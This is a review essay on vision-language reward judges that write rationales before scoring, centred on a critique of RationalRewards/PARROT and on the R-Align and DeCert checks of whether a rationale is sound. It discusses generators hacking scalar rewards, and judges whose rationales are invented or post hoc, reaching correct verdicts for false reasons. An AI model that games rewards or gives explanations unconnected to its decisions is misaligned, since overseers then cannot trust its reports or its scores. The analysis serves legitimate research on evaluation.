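# Vision-language judges that write rationales before scoring: can their explanations be verified, and what follows for reward modelling?

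## How judges that write rationales work, and how a rationale can be checked

A reward model scores or compares the outputs of another model. Developers use one when asking people to judge every output would be too slow or expensive, either to pick the best of several candidates or to supply the reward when they train a generator by reinforcement learning. Picking alone can improve results considerably. In *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 choose among eight GPT-4o answers to each question in EMMA, a test of reasoning with images, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32% to 45%.

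The reward model for images, videos and answers about them is now often a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and writes text. Some of these models write a rationale, an assessment in ordinary language, before they give a score or a preference. Developers hope that rationales will make the reward more accurate, harder to exploit and open to inspection. Whether a rationale helps with inspection depends on what kind of text it is. It may describe what the model picked up from the image. It may also justify a verdict that was already fixed, and it may make false claims about the image. These kinds of rationale can look the same to a reader, and the usual training methods do little to separate them.

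### From preference pairs to a number

The raw material is the preference pair: one prompt, two outputs, and a record of which output people preferred. Suppose the prompt asks for three red cups on a wooden table. Image A shows three cups, image B shows two, and people prefer A. A scalar reward model gives each image a number, r_A and r_B, and no explanation. The Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, turns the two numbers into a probability that people prefer A:

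$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the difference is 0.8, which gives a probability of about 0.69 that people prefer A. Training adjusts the model to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice people made. People preferred A here, so this penalty is 0.37. If they had preferred B, it would have been 1.17, and training would have pushed the two scores the other way much harder. Only the difference enters the formula, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same result. A score of 1.2 therefore does not mean that an image is good, nor does it show that the number of cups decided the preference.

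In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a scorer of this kind for generated images. Their annotators ranked the images made for each of 8,878 prompts, which yielded 136,892 pairs. On prompts held back for testing, the model's preference accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it picked the preferred image, was 65.14%. CLIP score, an older measure of how well an image matches a text, reached 54.82%. The model's accuracy was close to the rate at which two of the annotators agreed with each other, about 65.3%.

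### Judges that write before they decide

A generative judge is a VLM or language model that does the same job by writing. It typically names the criteria that matter for the prompt (the number of cups, the material of the table, the finish of the image), assesses the output on each, and ends with a verdict. In pointwise judging it scores one output, and in pairwise judging it picks the better of two. A single model can do both. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained one on about 236,000 examples, with separate instructions for each form.

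It is not settled whether pairwise or pointwise judging is better. Pairwise judging fits the format of the data, but judges tend to favour whichever output comes first. *GenArena* (2026) therefore runs every comparison in both orders, records a tie where the verdicts conflict, and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results to rank the image generators. It argues against pointwise scoring because the scores are not self-consistent. By contrast, *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that judges trained specifically to judge did better on average with pointwise scoring than with pairwise. Those judges assessed written answers about images, whereas *GenArena* compares generated images, so both findings may hold.

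A written verdict still has to become a number if it is to serve as a reward. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, showed a simple way, using solutions to mathematics problems. Their judge writes a rationale, then meets the question whether the answer is correct, and the score is the probability it gives to the word "Yes":

$$\text{score} = p(\text{Yes} \mid \text{problem, solution, rationale})$$

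Because any one rationale may contain mistakes, the method samples 32 and averages their scores. The formula conditions the verdict on both the rationale and the solution itself, or the image in the visual case, but does not specify how much weight the model gives each.

Judges moved from returning only scores to writing rationales over about two years. In 2023, *ImageReward* and other image scorers returned a scalar. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues trained judges to write before scoring, and Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) did so for general assistant answers in *Generative Reward Models*. Their untrained judge reached 67.75% preference accuracy when it reasoned first and 52.25% when it gave the verdict directly. After training on preference pairs, however, a scalar model, a judge without rationales and their best judge with rationales all reached about 73 to 74% on familiar data, and the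 generative judges did better mainly on unfamiliar data. *LLaVA-Critic* (2024) extended scores and rankings with written justifications to answers about images. During 2025, several groups began to train multimodal judges by reinforcement learning, and Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) describe and extend this work in *MSRL*. Scalar models remained competitive. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025), a scalar model, had the highest accuracy averaged over task types (70.0%) in its developers' own comparison on VL-RewardBench, which included commercial models.

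### What the training rewards

The reinforcement learning step matters most for what a rationale is worth. In *MSRL*, the judge writes its reasoning in one marked block and its preference in another. It earns one point if the output has the required format and one point if the preference matches the human label. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several outputs for the same input and reinforces each according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average, usually measured in standard deviations. For example, if the human label for the pair of cup images is A, and six of eight well-formatted outputs choose A, those six earn 2 points each, the other two earn 1, and the average is 1.75. The outputs that chose A are about 0.58 standard deviations above the average, so they are reinforced, while those that chose B are about 1.73 below it, so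 they are discouraged. If all eight choose A, they earn the same reward and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

Neither point depends on what the reasoning block says, though the block must be present. An output that miscounts the cups but ends in A gets the same reward as one that counts them correctly and ends in A. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) uses the same kind of reward for a judge of written stories, with one bit for a verdict that matches the label. Supervised methods are similar. *CE-RM* (2026) describes two common ones, which are copying a stronger model's reasoning and letting the judge write its own evaluations, then keeping those whose verdict agrees with the label. A third method, which Mahan and colleagues also use, gives a model the correct verdict and asks it to reason backward from there, so the rationale is post hoc by design.

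*MSRL* first trains the judge on text preferences only, with the vision encoder frozen. The second stage uses captions in place of images, and reinforcement learning uses real images and videos only at the end. This training raised preference accuracy, the usual measure, from 66.6% to 75.9% on VL-RewardBench. But the judge learns much of how to write an assessment before it is trained on any images.

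### The benchmarks

Three sets of preference pairs recur in this field, and all three score the verdict.

Multimodal RewardBench 2 has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating images, editing them, producing mixed sequences of text and images, and reasoning with images. Hu and colleagues present every pair in both orders. The best judge in their tests, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with the human preference 76.3% of the time on average, against more than 90% for people. Part of that gap comes from the selection of pairs, because for the three generation tasks the team dropped pairs that nine machine judges found easy and pairs on which the human raters diverged. (The first Multimodal RewardBench, by Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, is a different set: 5,211 pairs of answers written by VLMs.)

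VL-RewardBench holds 1,250 pairs of written answers about images, 749 of them chosen to expose claims about things that are not in the picture.

GenAI-Bench comes from a public voting site for generated images, edits and videos. Jiang, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Arena*, asked visitors to choose between two anonymous outputs or to vote "tie" or "both bad". The labels are noisy. When the team reviewed 303 usable votes, they judged 21 (6.93%) plainly wrong and another 51 defensible either way. *RubricRM* (2026) also reports mismatched images and wrong labels in the set, and gives results on both the original and a verified version. It drops the ties, leaving two options instead of four, so its figures are not comparable with the 49.19% that Jiang and colleagues measured for GPT-4o. Another team published a different benchmark under the same name in 2024, and Hu and colleagues cite that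 one.

### Three checks of a rationale

Preference accuracy does not test the rationale a judge writes before its verdict. There are three ways to check that rationale, each against different evidence. In the cups example, the judge might write that A has the right number of cups and that the lettering on B is distorted, and then prefer A, even though B has no lettering.

Label recovery tests whether a rationale leads a reader to the preference that people expressed. The tester removes the verdict, gives the rest to a person or a second model, and asks which output people preferred. A reader of the cups rationale will say A, since one claim supports A and the other counts against B, so the rationale passes. Because the test checks the reader's answer against the human label, a flawless rationale would fail about 7% of the time on a set where 7% of the votes are wrong.

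A rationale is visually grounded if its claims are true of the images. To test this, the tester splits the rationale into single claims and checks each against the picture. If "A has three cups" is true but "B's lettering is distorted" describes something that isn't there, one of the two claims fails, regardless of which image people preferred. There is some reason to expect such failures, since Li and colleagues found that judges erred on more than 67% of the pairs that depended on whether an object was present or what it was, and on 41.8% of the reasoning pairs. The comparison is imperfect because the team chose the general and hallucination pairs that four small models had all got wrong, but did not filter the reasoning pairs that way. Even so, commercial judges far larger than those four did badly on the filtered pairs.

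The third property, causal dependence, is whether the verdict would change if the rationale did. Reading the rationale cannot show this, so a tester has to keep the prompt and both images fixed, alter the rationale, and have the judge give its verdict again. For example, the tester could delete the sentence about lettering, or change "three cups" to "two cups", and check whether the probability of A changes. Nobody has done this for the cups example, so its causal dependence is unknown. A model that writes its verdict before its explanation cannot have based that verdict on that explanation. Writing the explanation first makes dependence possible but does not guarantee it.

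A rationale that passes one check can still fail the others. The false claim about lettering helps the rationale pass label recovery, because it counts against the image that people liked less. If the true sentence about the number of cups is removed, a reader who sees only the false one will still choose A. A reward for label recovery alone therefore does not train a judge to stop inventing lettering. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem when they kept only rationales that ended in a correct yes or no. The remaining rationales were still often poor, they report, because a judge that guesses is right half the time.

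A rationale can also be true but unhelpful. For example, "Both images show red cups on a wooden table" may be accurate, but it doesn't help a reader work out which image people preferred.

Even a rationale that passes both checks may have played no part in the decision. The judge could have registered the number of cups directly from the image and been bound to answer A whatever it wrote. The decision may also have depended on something the rationale omits. Hu and colleagues found a strong influence of this kind in their reasoning task. When one answer contained images and the other was text only, GPT-5 agreed with the human preference 88.2% of the time if the preferred answer had images, and 38.9% if it did not. If a judge with this bias wrote only about the logic of the two answers, every sentence could be accurate and the reader would still not learn what determined the verdict.

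Causal dependence on the rationale is not a merit by itself. A judge that writes "B has three cups" and then prefers B because of that sentence depends completely on its rationale, but fails the other two checks. The test is also hard to interpret when the altered text contradicts the image. If the tester writes that A has two cups and the judge still answers A, the judge may be ignoring its rationales, or it may have looked at the image again and rightly rejected a false sentence. To distinguish the two, the tester would also have to repeat the test with the images withheld during the verdict, so that the judge has only the text.

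## RationalRewards: rationales written to fit known preferences

In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) train a judge on rationales that a model writes after being given the verdict. They show a large VLM two images, tell it which one people preferred, and ask it to explain the preference. A smaller VLM then learns to write similar explanations without seeing the answer. This approach is attractive because preference records are plentiful, while paying people to write out their reasons would be too expensive at this scale. The finished judge, also called RationalRewards, has 8 billion parameters and assesses both images generated from a prompt and edits of existing images.

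### The case for explaining a score

Suppose one attempt at the cups prompt shows three cups on a badly warped table, and another shows two cups on a flawless table. A scalar reward model might give both the same number. RationalRewards scores up to four dimensions from 1 to 4, with decimals. It could give the first image 3.8 for text faithfulness (whether the image follows the prompt) and 2.0 for physical and visual quality, and give the second image 2.0 and 3.8. The other two dimensions are image faithfulness, used for edits that should leave parts of the original unchanged, and text rendering, used for prompts that ask for lettering. Wang and colleagues took all four from Multimodal RewardBench 2.

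*RationalRewards* argues that this separation makes the reward harder to exploit. A generator trained on one number can raise it through any feature the reward model happens to favour, such as a glossy finish. A judge that must justify each score in words should be less likely to award a high score that nothing in the image supports. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) argues similarly, citing a generator optimised against HPSv3, a widely used scalar reward model. The generator produced an image that looked appealing and earned a high reward but broke specific requirements of the prompt.

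*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests one reason for such failures. HPSv3 was built by training a general VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on preference data, and this training made it worse at the visual reasoning needed to match an image to a text. The study also found that popular reward models are unreliable on composition, spatial relations and number, so they could easily miss an error such as the wrong number of cups.

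A written critique can also be reused directly in a revised prompt. For example, "the image shows only two cups" identifies what to change, which a score of 1.2 does not.

Finally, Wang and colleagues say that they need 10 to 20 times less training data than comparable scalar models. They start from about 80,000 preference pairs and cite 200,000 for EditReward, a scalar model for edits, and over a million for UnifiedReward. The EditReward figure is only 2.5 times their total, or about seven times their 30,000 editing pairs. UnifiedReward's own developers described a training set of about 236,000 examples, roughly three times as many as Wang and colleagues use. The claim therefore holds only against the figure of over a million for UnifiedReward. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that part of the reduction comes from knowledge already in the large VLM.

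### PARROT, step by step

The training method is Preference-Anchored Rationalization, or PARROT. Call the large VLM the teacher and the smaller one the student. Let *x* stand for the prompt and the two images, *y* for the human preference, and *z* for a rationale. The student should give a high probability to *y* when it sees *x*. To calculate that probability exactly, one would have to add up the contributions of every rationale the student might write, which is impossible. Wang and colleagues therefore work with the evidence lower bound, a quantity that can never exceed the logarithm of the probability they care about:

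$$\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log P_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big]\;-\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,P_\theta(z\mid x)\big)$$

Here *q* is the teacher, which is given the preference, and *P_θ* is the student. The first term is high when the rationale makes the preference easy to predict. The second term subtracts the divergence between the teacher's rationales and those the student would write without being given the preference.

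Suppose that only two rationales are possible for the cups pair. The first is a count of the cups, after which the student chooses A 90% of the time. The second is praise for the light in B, after which the student chooses A 20% of the time. If the student writes the first rationale 60% of the time, its probability of choosing A is 0.62, and the log of that is −0.48. If the teacher always writes the first rationale, the first term of the bound is log 0.9, or −0.11, and the divergence is log(1/0.6), or 0.51. Subtracting the divergence gives a bound of −0.62. If the student learns to write the first rationale 90% of the time, the bound rises to −0.21 and the probability of A rises to 0.83.

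Neither term measures whether a rationale is true. A rationale about invented lettering that led the student to A 90% of the time would score just as well on the first term. The second term could in principle discourage it, since a student given an image without lettering should assign that text a low probability. But the teacher stays fixed during training, so the second term only moves the student towards the teacher's rationales and doesn't correct the teacher when they misdescribe the image.

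In the first of the method's three phases, the teacher, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, receives the prompt, the images, a scoring guide and a line that begins "Hint: human preference is". It writes a justification, a score for each image and a winner for each dimension, then a summary. Wang and colleagues include the hint because even strong VLMs often disagree with people, so an unaided teacher would write many fluent arguments for the wrong image. *RubricRM* also gives its teacher the human label, and it warns users against reading the resulting rubrics as guaranteed causal explanations.

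The second phase filters the rationales. The teacher rereads each rationale without the hint and predicts which image is preferred, and the rationale is kept only if the prediction matches the human preference. About 72% pass, leaving about 57,600 of the 80,000 pairs. In the third phase, the student, built on Qwen3-VL-8B, learns through supervised training to generate the remaining rationales from the prompt and images alone.

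The student also needs to score single images, because reinforcement learning and prompt revision both require it, and a judge trained only on pairs often does this poorly. So the teacher also assesses each image separately, using the surviving pairwise rationale as a reference, and gives absolute scores with a justification for each. This adds about 98,000 pointwise examples, and the student trains on the pairwise and pointwise examples together.

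The mathematical bound does not cover the pointwise step, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They assume that the new texts inherit the quality of the old ones, and they describe no second filter. They name two possible failures. The absolute scores may be badly calibrated even when the order is right, and the score of one image may still reflect the image the teacher compared it with. To address the second, they include the instruction "Act as if you assess by your own judgement" in the prompt, which also forbids any mention of the reference comment. Such an instruction can change how the text reads, but it cannot ensure that the comment did not affect the score. A student trained on this text also learns to write as though each assessment came from a fresh look at the image.

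The templates also differ in order: the pairwise template puts each justification before its scores, while both pointwise templates, one for training data and one for prompt revision, put each score before the justification that explains it. The score for text faithfulness, which comes first, therefore cannot depend on any justification, and later scores can depend only on the justifications for earlier dimensions. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's central description of a judge that critiques before it scores.

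### What the filter catches

Wang and colleagues write the filter as a condition that equals 1 when a rationale passes and 0 when it fails:

$$C(x,y,z)=\mathbb{I}\Big[\arg\max_{y'}P_{\text{Teacher}}(y'\mid x,z)=y\Big]$$

The teacher prompt in the RationalRewards appendix contains only the user's instruction and the rationale, and the teacher is asked to choose the better image based on that rationale. According to the paper's commentary, the teacher must answer from the rationale alone. The formula suggests that the teacher could also compare the rationale with the images, since *x* includes them. But even if the software did attach the images, the question would still be about what the rationale implies.

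The filter would therefore miss invented lettering in the cups example. The teacher could write that both images show three red cups but that smeared lettering spoils B. Both claims about B are false, but the rationale would still point to A and enter the training set. The filter would remove a true remark that the light in B is a little softer, because it points to B.

The check is also easier than recovering the label from a rationale with the verdict removed, because the teacher sees the entire rationale, including the scores, the winner on each dimension and the summary. The teacher can often answer by reading off the winners, so passing the check is weak evidence that the justifications support them.

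Wang and colleagues describe three common kinds of rejected rationale. Some ignore the hint and argue for the other image, some are too vague to separate the two, and some describe things that are not there. Their example of the last kind describes a clear sunset in image A when none is visible, which leads the teacher to the wrong preference. The filter rejects this rationale because the invented sunset favours the wrong image. If people had preferred A, the same sunset would have counted as support. The hint makes this problem worse because it encourages the teacher to invent details that favour the preferred image, which the filter cannot detect. The paper does not report how many rationales were rejected for each reason, or the error rate among the 72% that pass.

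Wang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They use "explanatory" to mean predictively sufficient, so a rationale is valid if it contains enough information to predict the preference. By that definition, the filter works as intended and the text about smeared lettering is a valid explanation. The definition is coherent, but it does not support their further statement that the filter discards hallucinations, because the filter discards only those that hurt the prediction.

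A better defence is that the student has to predict the teacher's text from the images. Inventions that vary at random are hard to predict, so training may mostly pass on what the images support, although the student would still learn the teacher's habitual inventions. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) offers some support. Averaged over four student models, supervised training on a teacher's rationales produced the best-grounded rationales, ahead of both untrained models and models rewarded only for correct answers. However, the untrained models had the highest sensitivity between rationale and decision. Training on a teacher's explanations may therefore improve what a model writes about an image without making its decision depend more on what it writes.

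A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its rationales are true. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026) examined models that classify images and text as safe or unsafe and explain why. Methods that improved classification did not reliably make the explanations better grounded, and neither did moving from a 7-billion-parameter VLM to a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model is one generation older than PARROT's teacher, so the result may not transfer exactly, but it is a reason to check how well the teacher's rationales are grounded before trusting them.

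The wording of the teacher's prompt may matter too. *JPO* (2026) describes a model that predicts criminal judgments from case texts, trained on explanations from a teacher that saw the correct judgment. When the prompt was unconstrained, the teacher argued backwards from the answer. Prompting it to reason forwards from the facts improved the trained model's predictions of criminal sentences and its responses when lawyers changed one fact that should reverse the outcome. PARROT's pairwise template puts justifications before winners, a forward order, but Wang and colleagues did not compare it with an alternative or edit the images to test whether the judgments changed accordingly.

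### How accurate the judge is

The table shows the preference accuracy, in per cent, reported by Wang and colleagues. Their "plain distillation" ablation trains the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text from the same teacher, but without preference-anchored rationales.

| Benchmark (number of pairs) | Qwen3-VL-8B before training | Plain distillation | RationalRewards | Teacher | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
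|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, generation (1,000) | 59.4 | 57.4 | 64.2 | 64.1 | 70.5 |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, editing (1,000) | 61.7 | 65.6 | 70.3 | 67.3 | 71.3 |
| EditReward-Bench (133) | 51.9 | 56.8 | 66.2 | 64.2 | 71.3 |
| GenAI-Bench, generation (1,700) | 55.1 | 59.3 | 69.8 | 66.9 | 66.2 |
| GenAI-Bench, editing (900) | 50.1 | 62.8 | 80.1 | 76.3 | 78.9 |

Wang and colleagues call RationalRewards competitive with Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is fair for image editing on the two larger benchmarks, where it is 1.0 point behind on one and 1.2 ahead on the other. It trails by 5.1 points on EditReward-Bench, but that benchmark has 133 pairs, so the gap is about seven answers. For generated images, it is 3.6 points ahead on GenAI-Bench and 6.3 behind on Multimodal RewardBench 2. Gemini 3 Pro beats RationalRewards in all five comparisons. Wang and colleagues also describe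 their model as approaching GPT-5, but their comparison has no results for GPT-5.

The claim that RationalRewards clearly surpasses every open scalar model is too strong, because HPSv3 matches it on one of two benchmarks. The RationalRewards paper leaves HPSv3 out of its table, although 50,000 of its pairs come partly from HPDv3, the dataset released by HPSv3's developers. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models. On the generation part of GenAI-Bench, HPSv3 scored 70.8% and RationalRewards 69.8%, a difference within sampling error. On the generation part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, which is harder, RationalRewards led by 64.2% to 60.2%.

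The ablation is the best evidence that PARROT adds something. Plain distillation scores 57.4% on the generation part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, which is 2 points below the model before any training and 6.8 points below RationalRewards. On the editing part of GenAI-Bench, it trails RationalRewards by 17.3 points, so copying the teacher is clearly not enough. RationalRewards also beats its teacher on all five sets, though by only 0.1 points on the first. It could hardly do so without information the teacher lacked, which comes from the human labels.

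But this explanation also limits what the ablation can prove. Unlike plain distillation, RationalRewards has labels behind its training texts, a filter that enforces them, and explanations that fit them. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to structured rationalisation, but the labels alone might account for much of it. Training the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same 57,600 pairs with the preference as the only target would test this, but neither the main text nor the appendices report such a run. The omission matters because Mahan and colleagues, who did run comparisons of this kind on text, found that scalar and generative judges reached about the same accuracy on familiar data.

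The nearest substitute is a comparison with EditReward. Wang and colleagues took their editing pairs from the EditReward dataset and trained one version of their judge on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is similar in size to EditReward's 7-billion-parameter model. Despite training on far fewer pairs, that version leads EditReward by 1.3 points on the editing part of Multimodal RewardBench 2 (68.5% to 67.2%), by 6.6 on EditReward-Bench and by 10.0 on the editing part of GenAI-Bench. This is encouraging for rationales, but the judge also learned from a 32-billion-parameter teacher, which EditReward did not have. Wang and colleagues say this version beats earlier scalar models, but on the generation part of GenAI-Bench it scores 66.4%, below the 67.9% of UnifiedReward, which they class as scalar.

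Rationales could also help during training but be unnecessary afterwards. *Z-Reward* (2026) describes a second model that learns to reproduce a reasoning judge's score distributions without writing out any reasoning first. Outsiders could test such possibilities on RationalRewards, since Wang and colleagues have released the model under a permissive licence.

### What the generator receives

For reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues use DiffusionNFT, a method that has the generator make a group of images for each prompt and then pushes it towards the ones with high rewards and away from the ones with low rewards. It needs one number per image, so they average the scores *s* over the set *D* of dimensions that apply:

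$$r=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}s_d$$

The cups prompt asks for no lettering and involves no source image, so *D* contains only two dimensions, text faithfulness and physical and visual quality. The image with three cups and a warped table gets (3.8 + 2.0)/2 = 2.9, and the image with two cups and a flawless table gets (2.0 + 3.8)/2 = 2.9. Training therefore treats them as equally good, as it would with the scalar model that scored them the same. Wang and colleagues say on their project page that the critique dimensions give denser learning signals during reinforcement learning. But the formula reduces the separate scores to their average, so the generator receives neither those scores nor the text of the rationale. In this setting, rationales can help only by improving the average.

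It does seem to be a better number. The next table shows overall scores on UniGenBench++, a test of how well generators follow prompts. MultiReward is the scalar baseline. The Qwen3-VL-32B column shows the results with the teacher itself as the judge. The figures in parentheses are the means of the ten category scores that Wang and colleagues list beside each overall score.

| Generator | Before training | MultiReward | Qwen3-VL-32B | RationalRewards |
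|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 60.97 (60.97) | 60.12 (60.08) | 66.53 (64.63) | 70.34 (67.94) |
| SD-3.5-Medium | 60.71 (60.68) | 62.55 (59.58) | 66.71 (62.71) | 70.56 (65.78) |
| Qwen-Image | 78.36 (78.35) | 75.61 (75.61) | 80.17 (79.57) | 82.60 (81.11) |

For the generators before training, the overall score equals the category mean to within 0.03 points. For those trained with RationalRewards, it is 1.5 to 4.8 points higher, and the paper does not explain the difference. If the category scores are right, the gains are about 7.0, 5.1 and 2.8 points, compared with 9.4, 9.9 and 4.2 based on the overall scores. RationalRewards ranks first on both measures. The running text also mistakenly compares FLUX.1-dev with baselines of 62.55 and 66.71, which belong to SD-3.5-Medium. The correct figures for FLUX.1-dev are 60.12 and 66.53, so the scalar reward left that generator slightly worse than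 before.

The improvement is uneven across categories. The text rendering score rises from 32.18 to 52.57 for FLUX.1-dev but falls from 15.23 to 10.05 for SD-3.5-Medium, even though text rendering is one of the dimensions the judge scores.

Wang and colleagues tested editing on two benchmarks, ImgEdit-Bench and GEdit-Bench-EN, with two editors. The last row covers prompt revision, which does not retrain the editor.

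| Method | FLUX.1 Kontext, ImgEdit | FLUX.1 Kontext, GEdit | Qwen-Image-Edit, ImgEdit | Qwen-Image-Edit, GEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.52 | 6.51 | 4.27 | 7.56 |
| Training with EditReward | 3.66 | 6.88 | 4.25 | 7.77 |
| Training with Qwen3-VL-32B | 3.67 | 6.82 | 4.25 | 7.79 |
| Training with RationalRewards | 3.84 | 7.37 | 4.38 | 8.29 |
| Prompt revision with RationalRewards | 4.01 | 7.23 | 4.43 | 8.33 |

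EditReward learned from human preferences and outputs only a score, while Qwen3-VL-32B can write critiques but has had no such preference training. The two perform almost equally well as rewards for editing, so on this evidence writing a critique gives no advantage alone. RationalRewards combines critiques with preference training and does better than both. The combination may explain the improvement, but RationalRewards also differs from EditReward in its data and its teacher, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Wang and colleagues also suggest that RationalRewards does better than the larger Qwen3-VL-32B because its scores are steadier. General VLMs give similar images quite different scores from one query to the next, and preference training reduces this variation. A steadier reward would help reinforcement learning even if nobody read the rationales.

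The choice of training prompts may also have helped. Wang and colleagues kept the prompts whose first images RationalRewards scored below 3.0 on average. If every run used those prompts, training concentrated on faults that this judge can detect.

### The evidence on reward hacking

The claim that rationales reduce reward hacking rests on training curves and example images. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-Image with a scalar reward in one run, the reward kept rising while the pictures visibly deteriorated. With RationalRewards, the reward rose and the sample pictures stayed good. The reward on held-out prompts also tracked benchmark scores for one text-to-image generator and one editor. Qwen-Image's score fell from 78.36 to 75.61 under MultiReward, which is also consistent with the claim.

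This is fair evidence that one judge was harder to exploit than two particular scalar models during these runs. Wang and colleagues report no human ratings of the images as training went on, no count of exploited outputs and no deliberate search for images that fool RationalRewards. They also do not test the same judge without rationales, so the curves cannot show that writing them made the difference. They propose that the judge is harder to exploit because it must produce coherent reasoning before it emits a score. But if it used the printed pointwise format during reinforcement learning, each score came before its justification, and reasoning could affect a score only through what the model had written about earlier dimensions.

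A study of text models offers more direct evidence. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned small judges with and without reasoning, used them to train other models, and graded those models with a much larger judge. Models trained with the non-reasoning judges received ever higher rewards while the larger judge's grades fell very low. With reasoning judges, the grades peaked higher and fell less, but they still fell. Reasoning seems to have delayed the exploitation of the judges, and a longer run with RationalRewards might show the same pattern.

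Other measures can also reduce reward hacking. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that generators trained on many different rewards drifted towards images with visible artefacts, and that combining rewards only partly solved this. Adding a small reward model that penalises artefacts improved realism and reduced hacking in several set-ups. RationalRewards scores physical and visual quality as a separate dimension, so part of its resistance to hacking may come from that score and would remain without the rationales.

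### Revising the prompt

In the Generate-Critique-Refine loop, the text does reach the generator. The generator makes an image, and RationalRewards scores it, justifies the scores and writes an improved request. If any score is below 3.0, the generator tries once more with the new request. If the image shows only two cups, for example, the new request might ask for exactly three separate red cups, all fully visible. The critique adds about 0.4 seconds per image, not counting the time to make a second image. Wang and colleagues compare this with 384 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for each generator, though their table of training settings gives about 16.

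RationalRewards reports that revision often matches or beats reinforcement learning. Revision scores higher in three of the four comparisons in the editing table, and reinforcement learning scores higher in the other, by 7.37 to 7.23 for FLUX.1 Kontext on GEdit-Bench-EN. However, it is unclear whether the revision row measures revision alone or revision on top of training. The abstract and captions present revision as an alternative that leaves the model unchanged. But according to the main text, revision raised the already trained FLUX.1 Kontext from 3.84 to 4.01, and the 4.43 for Qwen-Image-Edit also came from revision on top of training. If the main text is right, those figures show only that revision adds to the gains from reinforcement learning, not that it can replace it.

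PromptEnhance rewrites an editing request before the editor has made an image, so it cannot respond to faults in the result. On PICABench, which tests the physics of edited scenes, it raised FLUX.1 Kontext's score from 41.07 to 45.28 and Qwen-Image-Edit's from 49.71 to 50.97. Revising the request after a critique by RationalRewards gave scores of 48.12 and 55.65, compared with 44.25 and 54.11 for reinforcement learning with the same judge. Basing the revision on the failed image appears to help, although the two rewriting methods also use different models to write the requests.

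Wang and colleagues interpret the gains as evidence that generators have abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out. They call this a working hypothesis and concede that the revised request may supply context that would help any model. One could separate these explanations by pairing each image with a critique of another image for the same prompt. If the second attempts improved just as much, the accuracy of the critique would matter little. Accuracy should matter in some cases, since a generator given a complaint about nonexistent lettering may change a part of the picture that was already fine.

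The paper also describes a possible way to find such false complaints. Wang and colleagues trained a version of the judge to name the faulty region in a short phrase. One vision model then locates the phrase in the image, and another outlines the region. The paper shows examples but does not measure how often the outlined region contains the fault.

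## R-Align and DeCert: correct verdicts with unsound rationales

The filter behind RationalRewards keeps a rationale if it points to the output that people preferred, so it can't catch a judge that picks the right output for a bad reason. Two studies measure this failure in judges of written answers and train judges to avoid it. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge's reasons with a reference explanation. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeCert, which checks the rationale against the two answers without a reference. Neither study uses images, but the failure comes from rewarding only the verdict, which is also how developers often train image judges.

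### One pair of answers, two rationales

In an example of this problem from Sun and colleagues, the task is to calculate how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A divides the distance by the speed of light and gets 6.62 hours, which is correct. Answer B converts the speed to metres per hour incorrectly, dividing by 3,600 instead of multiplying, and gives a travel time of about five minutes.

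Sun and colleagues sampled two judgments of this pair from Qwen3-8B, a small language model, and both prefer A. One identifies the conversion error and gives it as the main reason. The other calls B's five minutes "factually correct" and prefers A mostly for its presentation. A reward for the verdict scores them equally. The RationalRewards filter would probably also keep both, since each supports A.

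### How R-Align compares reasons

R-Align gives a second model, the meta-judge, the question, both answers, the judge's rationale and a reference rationale. The meta-judge identifies the decisive factors in the reference and returns 1 if the judge's rationale explicitly names them, or 0 if it doesn't. If the reference cites a calculation error, a rationale that only complains about tone or vaguely says A is more detailed gets 0. Lai and colleagues did not test the light example, but a reference for it would presumably name the conversion error. The rationale that found the error would get 1, and the one that endorsed the five minutes would get 0.

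Lai and colleagues call a correct verdict with a failed rationale spurious correctness. For pair *i*, let *l̂ᵢ* be the judge's verdict, *lᵢ* the human label and *vᵢ* the meta-judge's decision. The rate is:

$$\text{S-Corr}=\frac{\sum_i \mathbb{I}(\hat l_i=l_i \,\wedge\, v_i=0)}{\sum_i \mathbb{I}(\hat l_i=l_i)}$$

If a judge is right on 75 of 100 pairs and 30 of those 75 rationales miss the decisive reason, the rate of unsound rationales among correct verdicts is 40%. The study also reports a fidelity score, the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the rationale pass. In this example, it is 45%.

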